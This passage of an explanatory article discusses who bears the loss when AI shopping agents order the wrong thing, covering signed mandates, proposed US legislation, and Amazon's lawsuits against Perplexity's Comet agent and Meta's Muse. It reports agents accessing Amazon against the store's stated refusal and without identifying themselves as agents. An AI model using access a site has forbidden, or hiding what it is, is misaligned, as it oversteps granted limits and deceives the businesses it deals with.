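The signatures can't prove that the approved order was the one the user wanted. The signature ties the user's key to the mandate, and a program can check that the order complies with the mandate. Neither step compares the mandate with what the user wanted, so an R-7 that doesn't fit the fridge passes both. If Smith had signed a basket with four cartons of eggs, the mandate would mostly help the grocer, because it would show which basket his key had approved but not whether he had read the list carefully.

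An intent mandate leaves more room for error, since thousands of products may satisfy "running shoes under $100". The user also signs the agent's restatement of the request. If the restatement leaves out a requirement and the user doesn't notice, the order can comply with the mandate and still be wrong.

Fortune describes how a fuller chain of evidence might work. The agent's maker would turn the request into limits that other companies' software can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the user would approve them before the agent starts. A digital signature would then tie those limits to the user's account, the agent and the task. A shop that checked them would reject the shirt order. The maker could still misinterpret the request, but the parties would at least have a specific limit to argue about.

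In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require certain agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. According to Fortune, the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies' systems.

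### The case for charging each party

It is reasonable to argue that users should bear the loss, because they choose to delegate, save time by doing so and know best what they want. They can also set a spending limit or use a separate account with a small balance, as Kiplinger recommends. But users can't inspect the model or repair its faults, and the approval experiments suggest that many people miss errors even when a prompt shows them. Usman's wasted trip also weakens this case, because he had never agreed to deal with an agent.

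The agent's maker is in a better position to reduce errors than its users. Suppose an agent places a million orders, 1% are wrong and each mistake costs $15. The total loss is $150,000. If checking an order takes $1 worth of a user's time, checking all of them takes $1 million worth, and users would still miss some errors. A software change that halves the error rate is worth making if it costs less than $75,000. Only the maker can make that change, and it has less reason to if users bear the losses.

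An agent's maker can't know a preference the user never mentioned. If it had to refund every disappointing purchase, some users would blame the agent after changing their minds. The company might then make the agent ask for approval at every step or stop it from making purchases. Product liability law may offer little help with ordinary shopping errors. The EU's new directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, doesn't cover purely financial losses.

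Shops can often take back unwanted goods more cheaply than anyone else can deal with them. Some shops also design pages that steer visitors towards the wrong product, and it would be fair to charge a shop for an error that its misleading page caused. Otherwise, the shop has only filled the order it received. It can't resell returned eggs, and it may not know that an agent placed the order.

A card issuer could spread the losses over many customers, and it already has staff and procedures for disputes. At least one company, American Express, is willing to cover such losses. But an issuer normally sees the shop and the amount, not the request, so it can't easily tell whether the agent made a mistake or the customer regretted the purchase. If every issuer had to offer this cover, people who never use agents would probably help pay for it through higher fees.

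None of the four should bear every loss. The argument that the maker should pay is strongest when its agent breaks a recorded instruction, as with the shirt. If the request left the choice open and the user approved an accurate description of the order, the user has a weaker claim. Dividing losses this way requires reliable records of the instruction and the approval. Signed mandates would therefore be useful, even though they can't settle what the user wanted. This approach also doesn't deal with harm that money can't repair, such as the disclosure of an address.

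### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity and Meta

Making shops pay for agents' mistakes would give them another reason to keep agents out, as Amazon is already trying to do. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. Comet's agent shopped there anyway, without identifying itself to Amazon as an agent. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking) and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

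An appeals court lifted that order on August 4. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) turns on who "accesses" Amazon's computers:

1. The federal law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. To access a computer means to enter it.
2. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's.
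3. The agent is a tool and not a legal person, so it can't be the one entering.
4. The user therefore accesses Amazon with the agent's help, and Amazon is unlikely to prove that Perplexity does.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. They deliberately kept the decision narrow, leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other ways, such as for causing harm. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling therefore only weakly supports the idea that users are liable for their agents' mistakes. The judges noted that courts had decided almost no cases about responsibility for agents. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how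 these laws apply to agents.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10, the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the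 outcome because it offers its own shopping agents.

The message sent to Muse users says that access by an unauthorised agent breaks the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". So although the appeals court's reasoning protects users from a hacking claim, they may still be breaking their contract with Amazon. Users could also lose an account. Direct Message News reports that some platforms have banned users of Instinct.

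The August ruling may also protect some agents better than others. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the ruling as applying to agents that run on the shopper's own machine. Muse uses a browser on a remote computer that Meta provides, so Meta's systems probably contact Amazon's directly. The judges left open whether a company could control an agent in a way that makes the company the one entering the site. A case about a remote browser would test that question more directly than the Comet case did.
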